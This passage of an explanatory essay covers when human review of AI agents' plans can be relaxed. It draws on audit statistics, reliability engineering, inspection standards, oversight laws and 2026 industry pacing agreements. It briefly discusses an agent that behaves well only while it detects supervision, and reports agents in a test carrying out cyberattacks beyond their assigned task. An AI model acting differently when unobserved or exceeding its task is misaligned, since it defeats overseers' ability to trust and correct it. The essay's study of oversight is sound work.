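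If a team fails the audit, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the team's unit would lose its authority to release anything. So although the audit examines finished work, it can come before a release that would do harm.

Bodkin and colleagues use the detection formula to work out how many audits a company needs. They replace q with the share of contributions that would fail and k with the number of audits. If a quarter would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

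They estimate that a three-month pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. The main expense for a large AI company would be pausing a release, but the pilot wouldn't include binding pauses.

Nobody has tried these audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to detect the gaps. A team can also understand its work thoroughly and still overlook a dangerous flaw. The audit would mainly give people a reason to read what their agents produce, because any of it might come up in an exam.

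### Which plans can wait for an audit?

Audits suit frequent plans that are cheap to reverse, such as small refunds or edits to a web page. In the example with 100 plans a day, 54 bad plans went ahead before the company fixed the agent. If each costs $100 to fix, the total is $5,400, while reading all 100 plans beforehand, at $60 each, would cost $6,000 every day. If each bad plan costs $100,000 instead, the total is $5.4 million, and a company shouldn't rely on the audit.

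A sample is of little use when plans are reversible but rare. Suppose a company reorganises its staff schedules 20 times a year and two of the plans are bad. A 5 percent sample has about a 10 percent chance of including a bad one. Reading all 20 costs only $1,200, so the company may as well review them beforehand. If waiting is expensive, it can instead read each plan soon after it takes effect, while it is still easy to reverse.

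Irreversible plans, such as surgery, still need approval beforehand. Audits of these plans are useful for checking the approvers, provided the auditor has information that the approver lacked. If an agent takes too many irreversible actions for people to approve them all, the company can make some of them reversible for a while, for instance by holding outgoing e-mails for an hour or keeping deleted files for a month. The audit then has to finish within that time. An auditor who works two weeks behind could still restore the files but could not stop the e-mails.

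## How long a clean record justifies lighter review?

An auditor who has sampled an agent's plans for months without finding a bad one will want to check it less, and so will a manager who has approved 3,000 plans in a row without regretting any. Whether lighter review is justified depends on how strong the evidence from such a record is and how much damage a failure would do.

### What 3,000 clean plans prove

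Suppose each plan has the same chance p of failing, whatever happened to the others. The chance that n plans in a row succeed is then (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, 3,000 plans in a row would all succeed only 5 percent of the time, and at higher rates even less often. So after 3,000 clean plans, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. In general, n clean trials put the failure rate below about

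3 / n

A clean record of any length can't rule out a failure rate that would average three failures over the next period of the same length.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss bad plans. If they recognise 60 percent of bad plans, the upper limit on the rate of bad plans is 0.17 percent after 3,000 plans that all looked clean. If they recognise 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit is 0.74 percent.

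In the break-even example, a reviewer caught 60 percent of harmful plans, and review cost $260 a plan in labour and delay. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, if each failure costs $100,000, the average loss is $100 a plan. Review would save $60 of that, which is less than it costs, so the company can stop reviewing every plan. If each failure costs $10 million, the average loss is $10,000 a plan, and review would save $6,000, so reviewing every plan is still worth the cost.

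The table shows how long a clean record has to be before the company can be 95 percent confident that review at $260 no longer pays. These lengths hold if the agent writes 20 plans each working day and people notice every failure.

| Loss from one failure | Failure rate at which review breaks even | Clean plans needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4.3% | 70 | 4 days |
| $100,000 | 0.43% | 700 | 7 weeks |
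| $1 million | 0.043% | 7,000 | 1.4 years |
| $10 million | 0.0043% | 70,000 | 14 years |

### Records that nobody could collect

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone can show that critical software is as safe as its buyers require. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

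Littlewood and Strigini imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The same formula works approximately for plans. After 3,000 clean plans, there is an even chance that the next 3,000 will include a failure, and about a 1 in 3,000 chance that the very next plan will fail. This estimate is less cautious than the 95 percent limit, but review would still be worth keeping where a failure costs $10 million, because it would save about $2,000 a plan. The software would have to run for a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, to give an even chance of a billion more.

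Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as mathematical proofs and a developer's past successes, and concluded that it raises confidence, but not nearly enough. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that their basic message still held, although faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing. With simulated testing, the main doubt is whether the simulation and the software that marks the results can be trusted. An AI company could likewise run an agent on 70,000 invented tasks in a few days. The reliability of the result would depend on how closely those tasks resembled real ones and how well the grader recognised bad plans.

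In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars did cause some deaths, measuring their rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

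Crashes of all kinds are much more common, at 190 reported per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million clean miles would be enough to match human drivers on that measure. Similarly, a company that reviews plans can soon learn whether an agent often makes small mistakes, but it will probably never collect enough plans to rule out a rare and ruinous mistake.

### Two written rules for relaxing

Factories and their customers have had rules for when a clean record justifies lighter inspection since the middle of the twentieth century. A buyer who can't check every item inspects a sample from each lot, a batch made under the same conditions, and accepts or rejects the whole lot. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), inspectors may take smaller samples after ten lots in a row have passed, if the samples contained few defects in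 total and production is steady. They return to normal inspection if they reject a single lot or production becomes irregular. If they reject two lots within five in a row, they tighten the inspection.

Ten lots are weak evidence. If an inspector takes 50 items from each and finds no defects, the 500 items put the defect rate below 0.6 percent. A record this short is enough for the rule because inspection continues. Suppose the inspector now takes 20 items from each lot and the defect rate rises to 5 percent. Each sample then has a 64 percent chance of containing a defect. If one defect is enough to reject a lot, normal inspection will probably return within two lots.

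The producer also can't decide on its own that it has earned lighter inspection. Under the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, a later standard, the government has to be satisfied with the contractor's quality system and has to want the change. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces the current international standard back to the earlier military one and reports that the new international edition adds a further step in which buyers skip inspecting some lots.

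The 1989 standard covers administrative procedures as well as goods, so it could plausibly apply to plans. But it is unsuitable for products that need defect rates measured in parts per million, and therefore for plans like those in the bottom row of the table, which need a failure rate of about 43 per million.

Meta has a comparable rule for the stored prompts that tell its AI tool RACER which routine code changes to make. RADAR may merge a prompt's changes without human review only if, over the previous 60 days, the prompt had no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers, and a minimum number of merged changes. Adams and colleagues don't publish that minimum, which determines how much evidence a good record provides.

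In Meta's 2024 data, about 1 in 600 changes caused an incident. To show with 95 percent confidence that a prompt does better than that, Meta would need about 1,800 changes from it without an incident. A prompt that produces 30 merged changes a day would reach that number in 60 days. One that produces 10 a day would reach only 600, enough to show that its incident rate is below 0.5 percent, which is three times the average. RACER merges about 3,000 changes a week in total, but each prompt needs its own record so that good results from other prompts can't make up for a bad one.

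Limiting rejections as well as incidents is sensible, because an incident shows a mistake that reviewers missed, while a rejection may show one that would have gone through without them. RADAR still checks each change with a risk score and an AI reviewer, so Meta isn't relying on the 60-day record alone. Meta doesn't require that record when a language model writes the edits for a codemod, but it vets the codemod's configuration beforehand and checks each change.

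### How people relax without a rule

Individual users rarely calculate anything before they stop checking. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much freedom people give its agents, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to a forum post, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent to about 9 percent of turns.

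Anthropic interprets the change as a steady growth in users' trust. It adds that Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to switch to the setting they preferred. The study also can't show whether users' trust was justified. A user who has watched 200 commands run without trouble can say only that fewer than 1.5 percent of such commands go wrong.

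Over three months, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45. The growth stayed smooth across new model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. It may also mean that users don't go back to checking closely when a new model comes out. If many users had, the longest stretches would probably have become shorter for a while.

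New users now start in auto mode before they have any experience of their own, so they depend on Anthropic's tests and the experience of its other customers. That record is far longer than any one person could build up, but it comes from other people's work.

### Four ways a record misleads

The 3/n rule assumes that future plans are like past ones, but often the tasks have changed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that engineers have no good way to convert it from one environment to another. Suppose 2,900 of an agent's 3,000 clean plans were small refunds and 100 were changes to contracts. The rule then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.1 percent for refunds but 3 percent for contracts. A manager who lets the agent handle contracts alone because of its 3,000 clean plans is relying almost entirely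 on evidence about refunds.

The company may also replace the model behind the agent. The new one may be better on average and still fail in cases that the old one handled well. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small correction to a program can introduce a new fault, and that running the corrected version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. They also give a formula for estimating, from a developer's past successes, the chance that its next product will succeed. After n successes in n attempts, someone who started with no opinion should put that chance at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If five models have all proved safe enough, the chance for the sixth is 6 in 7, or 86 percent. Littlewood and Strigini think such figures are probably optimistic, because successive products are seldom as alike as the formula assumes.

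An agent's record may be clean partly because reviewers caught its errors. Suppose 0.3 percent of an agent's plans are harmful, and a very good reviewer stops 90 percent of those. In 3,000 plans, about nine would be harmful and on average 0.9 would get through, so there is a 41 percent chance that no harm occurs. If the company then removes the reviewer because the record is clean, it should expect about nine harmful plans to get through in the next 3,000.

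Companies testing driverless cars had the same difficulty, because trained drivers sat ready to take over. Kalra and Paddock describe how the developers could analyse each takeover afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed without it. A company can do the same with plans if it records every correction a reviewer makes and counts the serious ones as failures.

Finally, an agent may behave differently once the checks are gone, even without bad intent. An agent that expects a person to look at its plan may leave a doubtful step for that person to decide, and without a reviewer it has to guess. It also loses the correction that a reviewer's refusals provide during the work. In a more worrying case, a system behaves well only while it detects supervision. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do this, with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during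 them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

A longer clean record under review doesn't show that an agent will behave well without it, because an agent that behaves well only under review would produce the same record as one that always behaves well. The company has to observe the agent when it has no sign that anyone will check. For example, the company could tell the agent that its plans will run without approval, while holding their effects for an hour and reading the plans. This works only if the agent can't tell that the effects are on hold.

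### When departures become normal

A record can also look clean because people have stopped counting what went wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage them, but engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The flight had ended safely, so they studied the damage, judged that there was enough safety margin and carried on. Damage appeared again on later flights, sometimes worse, and each safe return made it easier to accept. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against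 launching in unusually cold weather, but its managers overruled them, and a joint failed.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, engineers and managers followed their procedures, and in doing so gradually redefined a warning sign as an acceptable risk. The organisation was under constant pressure to keep to its launch schedule, but managers didn't knowingly break the rules to save time.

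All 24 earlier missions had come home, but under the 3/n rule, even 24 flights without problems could not rule out a failure rate of about 12 percent. The damaged O-rings were further evidence of danger, but a count of safe returns left them out. Similarly, an AI agent's plan might delete the wrong folder when someone happens to have a copy. If the company counts that plan as clean because nobody lost anything, the agent's clean record will keep growing until it deletes a folder that has no copy.

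### The case for relaxing

A company that never relaxes review may also use up time that reviewers could spend on riskier agents. At 15 minutes a plan, reading another 3,000 plans from an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 percent takes 750 hours. About three of those plans would be bad, and reviewers who recognise 60 percent of bad plans would catch about two. If the company has also started using a new agent whose plans are bad 2 percent of the time, reviewers would catch about 36 bad plans by spending the same 750 hours on that agent.

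The review the company keeps may not be worth much either, since reviewers who almost never find a problem tend to stop looking. An explicit decision to read one plan in ten properly is better than an ignored rule to read them all. Lighter checks also give a product's maker a reason to improve it. The 2026 edition of the international inspection standard offers them as an incentive for consistently good quality, according to Standards Norway's *NS-ISO 2859-1:2026* (2026).

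This argument depends on what the company does with the time it saves. The company may well become safer if it moves its reviewers to newer agents and less familiar tasks, but employing fewer reviewers would only cut costs.

### A rule that a company could defend

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices, and a wrong payment costs the company $10,000 on average. Review would cost more than it saves if the failure rate were below 4.3 percent. To be cautious, the company sets a stricter limit of 0.5 percent and writes it down before anyone looks at the results. The 3/n rule requires 600 plans without a failure to meet that limit, which takes six weeks at 20 plans per working day. Any serious error that a reviewer corrects counts as a failure.

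This standard is quite strict. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a fifth of the limit, would have only a 55 percent chance of completing 600 plans without a failure. The company could allow one failure if it required a longer record. The upper bound on the failure rate after one failure in n plans is about 4.7/n, so the record would need to cover about 950 plans. The same agent would then pass about 75 percent of the time.

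Once the agent has passed, reviewers keep reading a random share of its plans. The larger the share, the sooner they are likely to notice if the agent gets worse. If 5 percent of plans became bad, there would be one bad plan a day. Reviewers who read one plan in ten and recognise 60 percent of the bad ones would take more than three weeks, on average, to catch one. If they read one plan in four, they would take about seven working days.

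One bad plan in the sample restores full review, as one rejected lot restores full inspection in a factory. Managers will be tempted to explain the first bad plan away, so the rule should allow no exceptions until someone has found the cause. It should also apply to bad plans that did no harm, or the company would repeat NASA's mistake with the O-rings.

The clean record restarts at zero for each new model and each new kind of task. This reset is the most expensive part of the rule. If the company changes models every three months, reviewers will spend about six of every 13 weeks reading everything. The company can reduce this time by running the new model on old requests before it switches, which reveals some failures early, or by skipping some upgrades. A rival that carries its old record over to each new model avoids the expense, and its customers could not easily tell.

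## Can laws and agreements keep review in place under competition?

A company that restarts an agent's clean record whenever the model changes falls behind a rival that doesn't. If a law required both to restart it, neither would lose customers to the other by doing so.

### What a rule for everyone changes

In the two-firm game, each firm earned $260 more per plan by dropping review, although both would have earned more if neither had dropped it. A law that requires both firms to review their plans, with an average penalty above $260 per unreviewed plan, makes dropping review less profitable than keeping it. The firms have a financial reason to support such a law, because each earns $340 more per plan under it.

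A law can keep review in place under competition only if it covers all the rivals. If it binds only one of two firms, that firm earns $740 a plan and its rival earns $1,600. The bound firm is then worse off than with no law, and will probably lobby for repeal. The US market access rule avoided this problem by covering every broker with direct access to an exchange.

Someone also has to be able to check who is complying. If inspectors rarely catch skipped reviews, a fine large enough to deter firms from skipping them may be more than a small firm can pay.

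The hardest part of writing a rule on review is defining review so that approving plans without reading them doesn't count. A firm can obey a rule that "a person must approve each plan" by paying someone to approve them all. A better rule would require reviewers to catch a minimum number of planted harmful plans. Suppose inspectors slip 30 into a firm's queue and set the pass mark at 12. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of harmful plans would pass about 99 percent of the time, while reviewers who catch 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, would almost never pass. At 15 minutes a plan, the test would take 7.5 hours of reviewers' time. Inspectors would have to run it unannounced, or the firm would put its best people on duty that day.

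### Europe: the ability to intervene

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

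These provisions give a person the means to intervene but mostly don't require approval before the system acts. A bank could let its system reject loan applications while an employee with a stop button watches. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, because nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule has an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate.

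None of this applies yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

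The EU AI Act applies to systems sold in the EU wherever their makers are based, so an American supplier of a high-risk system can't undercut a French one by leaving out the stop button. But the act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing software or booking travel, so many of the agents whose plans people now struggle to read fall outside Article 14's human oversight rules.

Checking compliance will be harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement that oversight be effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but it is harder to confirm that the person next to it would press it in time. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, see a similar difficulty in enforcing awareness of automation bias. They also argue that the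 act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier may build a good screen for reviewing loan applications, but the bank decides how many applications each employee has to review in a day.

### California: a second look before a firing

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire an employee. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on such output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive a written notice that a person reviewed and corroborated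 the output, with contact details for someone who can answer questions.

The No Robo Bosses Act uses the word "corroborate", which is stronger than "approve", but it lets the reviewer use the same data that went into the software's output, as well as witness interviews or personnel files. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports a stricter rule, that the reviewer must bring separate evidence. A manager who looks at the attendance records behind a low attendance score could catch a mistake in the calculation, but not a faulty badge reader that never recorded the employee's arrival.

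The statute also leaves "primarily" undefined, as The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, so employers may claim that the software only informed a manager's decision. But once the other side has shown that an employer used software to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. Employers therefore have a reason to keep records of who checked what.

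The penalty is $500 per violation. If checking a dismissal takes $60 of a manager's time, an employer facing only this penalty saves money on average by skipping the check, unless the chance of being caught is at least 12 percent. Courts can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees, but only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring a case under the law. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages themselves (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

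Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, complaining that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

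Competition will probably put little pressure on the law that passed. An employer in Nevada can fire people a day sooner than one covered by the law, but hardly any customer would notice. Lawmakers can protect review most easily where an extra day costs firms almost nothing, but those firms also had the least reason to drop it.

### Nuclear launch: a promise that nobody can inspect

The best-known promise to keep a person in charge concerns nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them.

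The Lima statement is narrower than the American one because it covers only the decision. A leader could comply with it by deciding in person on the basis of an AI system's report of incoming missiles. The captain of the Vincennes also made his own decision, but he had been given a wrong report of the aircraft's altitude. The American wording addresses this problem better because it includes actions that inform the decision.

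Neither statement is a treaty, and each American administration can write its own nuclear policy. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check whether a person is still part of it. The promise rests mostly on self-interest, since a false alarm could destroy the country that acted on it. The break-even rule favors review here because the possible loss is almost unlimited and there are very few decisions to review. The pressure against review comes from the fear of losing one's missiles before anyone can order their launch, and it grows as the warning time shrinks.

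### Green's objection to oversight laws

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, thinks laws like these can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by public bodies, and found evidence suggesting that people can't do this oversight. He argues that the policies make things worse by legitimising flawed software. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the person who checks each decision, and the agency and its supplier can blame that person when a decision goes wrong.

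The evidence on AI agents mostly supports the first part of his argument. Anthropic's testers let through more than 86 percent of the dangerous commands. But Yan's participants stopped about 60 percent of the overreach they saw, so "can't" is too strong when people have few decisions to make and understand them.

The second part depends on what the agency would have done without the reviewer. If it would have abandoned the software, the oversight law did harm by making the software acceptable. If it would have used the software anyway, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors is better than none, provided nobody relaxes other safeguards because the reviewer is there. Green's survey of policies can't show which case is more common, and the answer probably varies. A welfare office under public scrutiny might have abandoned the software, but a software company adopting coding agents wouldn't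 have.

Green would still allow people a role in decisions, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review the proposal. The planted-error test is one way to show that oversight works. The agency would have to run it under normal working conditions, because reviewers who do well on ten cases in a quiet room may do badly after hundreds of cases.

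A related reply is to place the duty on the organisation rather than the individual reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and that companies tell users to double-check everything without giving them the means. An employer can reduce a workload of 240 plans a day that a reviewer can't refuse. If the employer pays when its reviewers miss things, it has a reason to hire more of them or slow the agent down. A reviewer who ignores an obvious danger is still at fault, and a law could hold both the reviewer and the employer responsible.

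### Other instruments

Lawmakers don't have to order review directly. They can also raise the cost of going without it, or remove the advantage of speed.

**Liability** makes a firm bear more of the loss when its AI causes harm. The law doesn't need to define review, because what the firm pays depends on the harm. But a firm can't pay out more than it owns, and lawsuits come too late to help victims of irreversible harm.

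Insurance can fix part of that. If the start-up with $200,000 in the bank has to buy cover for the full $500,000 of harm that a bad plan could do, the insurer expects to pay out $5,000 for each unreviewed plan and $2,000 for each reviewed one. If it sets premiums to match, review lowers the start-up's premium by $3,000 a plan. If it can't tell which firms review their plans, it has to charge every firm the same rate, and insured firms have even less reason to review than before. So insurers need a way to check compliance as much as regulators do.

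**Minimum waiting times** can remove the speed advantage that leads firms to drop review. If the law makes every plan of a certain kind wait 4 hours before it takes effect, whether or not anyone reads it, then a firm in the two-firm game that skips review wins no customers' orders from its rival, because both are equally slow. The firm that skips review earns $800 a plan, while a firm that uses the 4 hours to review earns $1,340. Reading a plan costs $60 of labour, so review is profitable as long as the reviewer catches more than 6 percent of harmful plans.

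An inspector can use timestamps to check that people waited the required time, without having to judge how attentive they were. American merger law already has a similar rule. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days so that officials can look for problems. But harmless plans have to wait too, and 4 hours would be far too long a delay in responding to a break-in on a computer network. Waiting times suit plans that are hard to reverse and seldom urgent, such as deleting a customer database or changing thousands of contracts.

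**Safety cases** require a firm to argue in writing, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough before starting it. Britain began to require them for offshore oil installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A company that uses AI agents might have to show which plans its reviewers see, how many planted errors they catch and what happens when the queue of plans grows. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows its agents best. The danger is that the company produces a long document whose claims nobody tests, much like Knight Capital's review of its own trading controls.

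**Outside evaluators** can examine more than the document. Under an arrangement that several AI developers discussed in 2026, they would work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They could watch whether people read what they approve, which is almost impossible to see from outside the company. Their independence depends on who pays them and whether the company can dismiss them. Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that California signed a law in 2026 to create a framework for independent audits of AI.

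### The 2026 agreements on pace

Leading AI developers have faced the same problem on a larger scale, where the review might cover the next, more capable model and the delay might last months. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which it improves its models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His two main reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and that agents in an OpenAI test had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

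Amodei proposed that every leading developer admit embedded evaluators to check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products.

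Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version is much weaker, because a developer can still use its best model to build the next one without releasing it.

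An evaluator who checks whether a company keeps its promises is limited by what the company has promised. In February, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause training, so evaluators who arrived later would have nothing to report if the company didn't pause. They would still be useful for exposing a company that falsely claimed to review its agents' work.

President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, says it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and TechRadar quotes a description of it as "morally binding". Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that four days before the signing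 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November.

| Agreement | What it commits anyone to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | The companies themselves |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody, except through public pressure |
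| US–China dialogue | Talk, and keep a channel open for incidents | Neither government |

None of the three limits how fast anyone may develop AI. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in the essay that announced Anthropic's pause on general releases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei presented his five main elements as a minimum and opposed a broad federal ban on state AI laws. Mowshowitz also questions Anthropic's strategy of trying to show that a careful company can succeed, because this requires staying near the front of the race, which pushes others to go faster.

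Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every firm in its current position would favor the leader. This is a good reason for someone other than the firms to write and enforce the rule, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong, because in the two-firm game the rule that protects the public also benefits the firms. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) similarly write in the Singapore Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them.

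### Does slowing down hand the lead to those who stay out?

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the slowdown an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei himself insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft.

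The objection matters because, if outsiders don't slow down, slowing the leading developers can't delay a dangerous capability by more than their original lead. Suppose the leaders are 12 months from the capability, and outsiders working at the same speed are 6 months behind them. If the leaders halve their speed, they'll need 24 months, but the outsiders will get there first, in 18. The slowdown then delays the first arrival by 6 months instead of 12.

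Amodei hopes slowing down could gain an extra year or two. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If those estimates are right and the developers of open-weight models don't slow down too, a slowdown by the leaders would gain a year at most.

Outsiders may also slow down when the leaders do, because some of them train on the output of the leaders' models and would have fewer new models to copy. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. But the leaders would need to know the size of that lead while they were slowing down, and Anthropic admits that it often lacks enough information about its competitors to tell. If the leaders agree to slow down only on the condition that nobody overtakes them, they could easily never start.

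The objection is much weaker against laws that require review of ordinary plans. A European bank doesn't need China to adopt Article 14, because a Chinese supplier that wants the bank's business has to meet it. Governments can enforce such a rule wherever the product is sold. That doesn't work for a race to build the most capable model, because a developer can build one at home without selling anything abroad.
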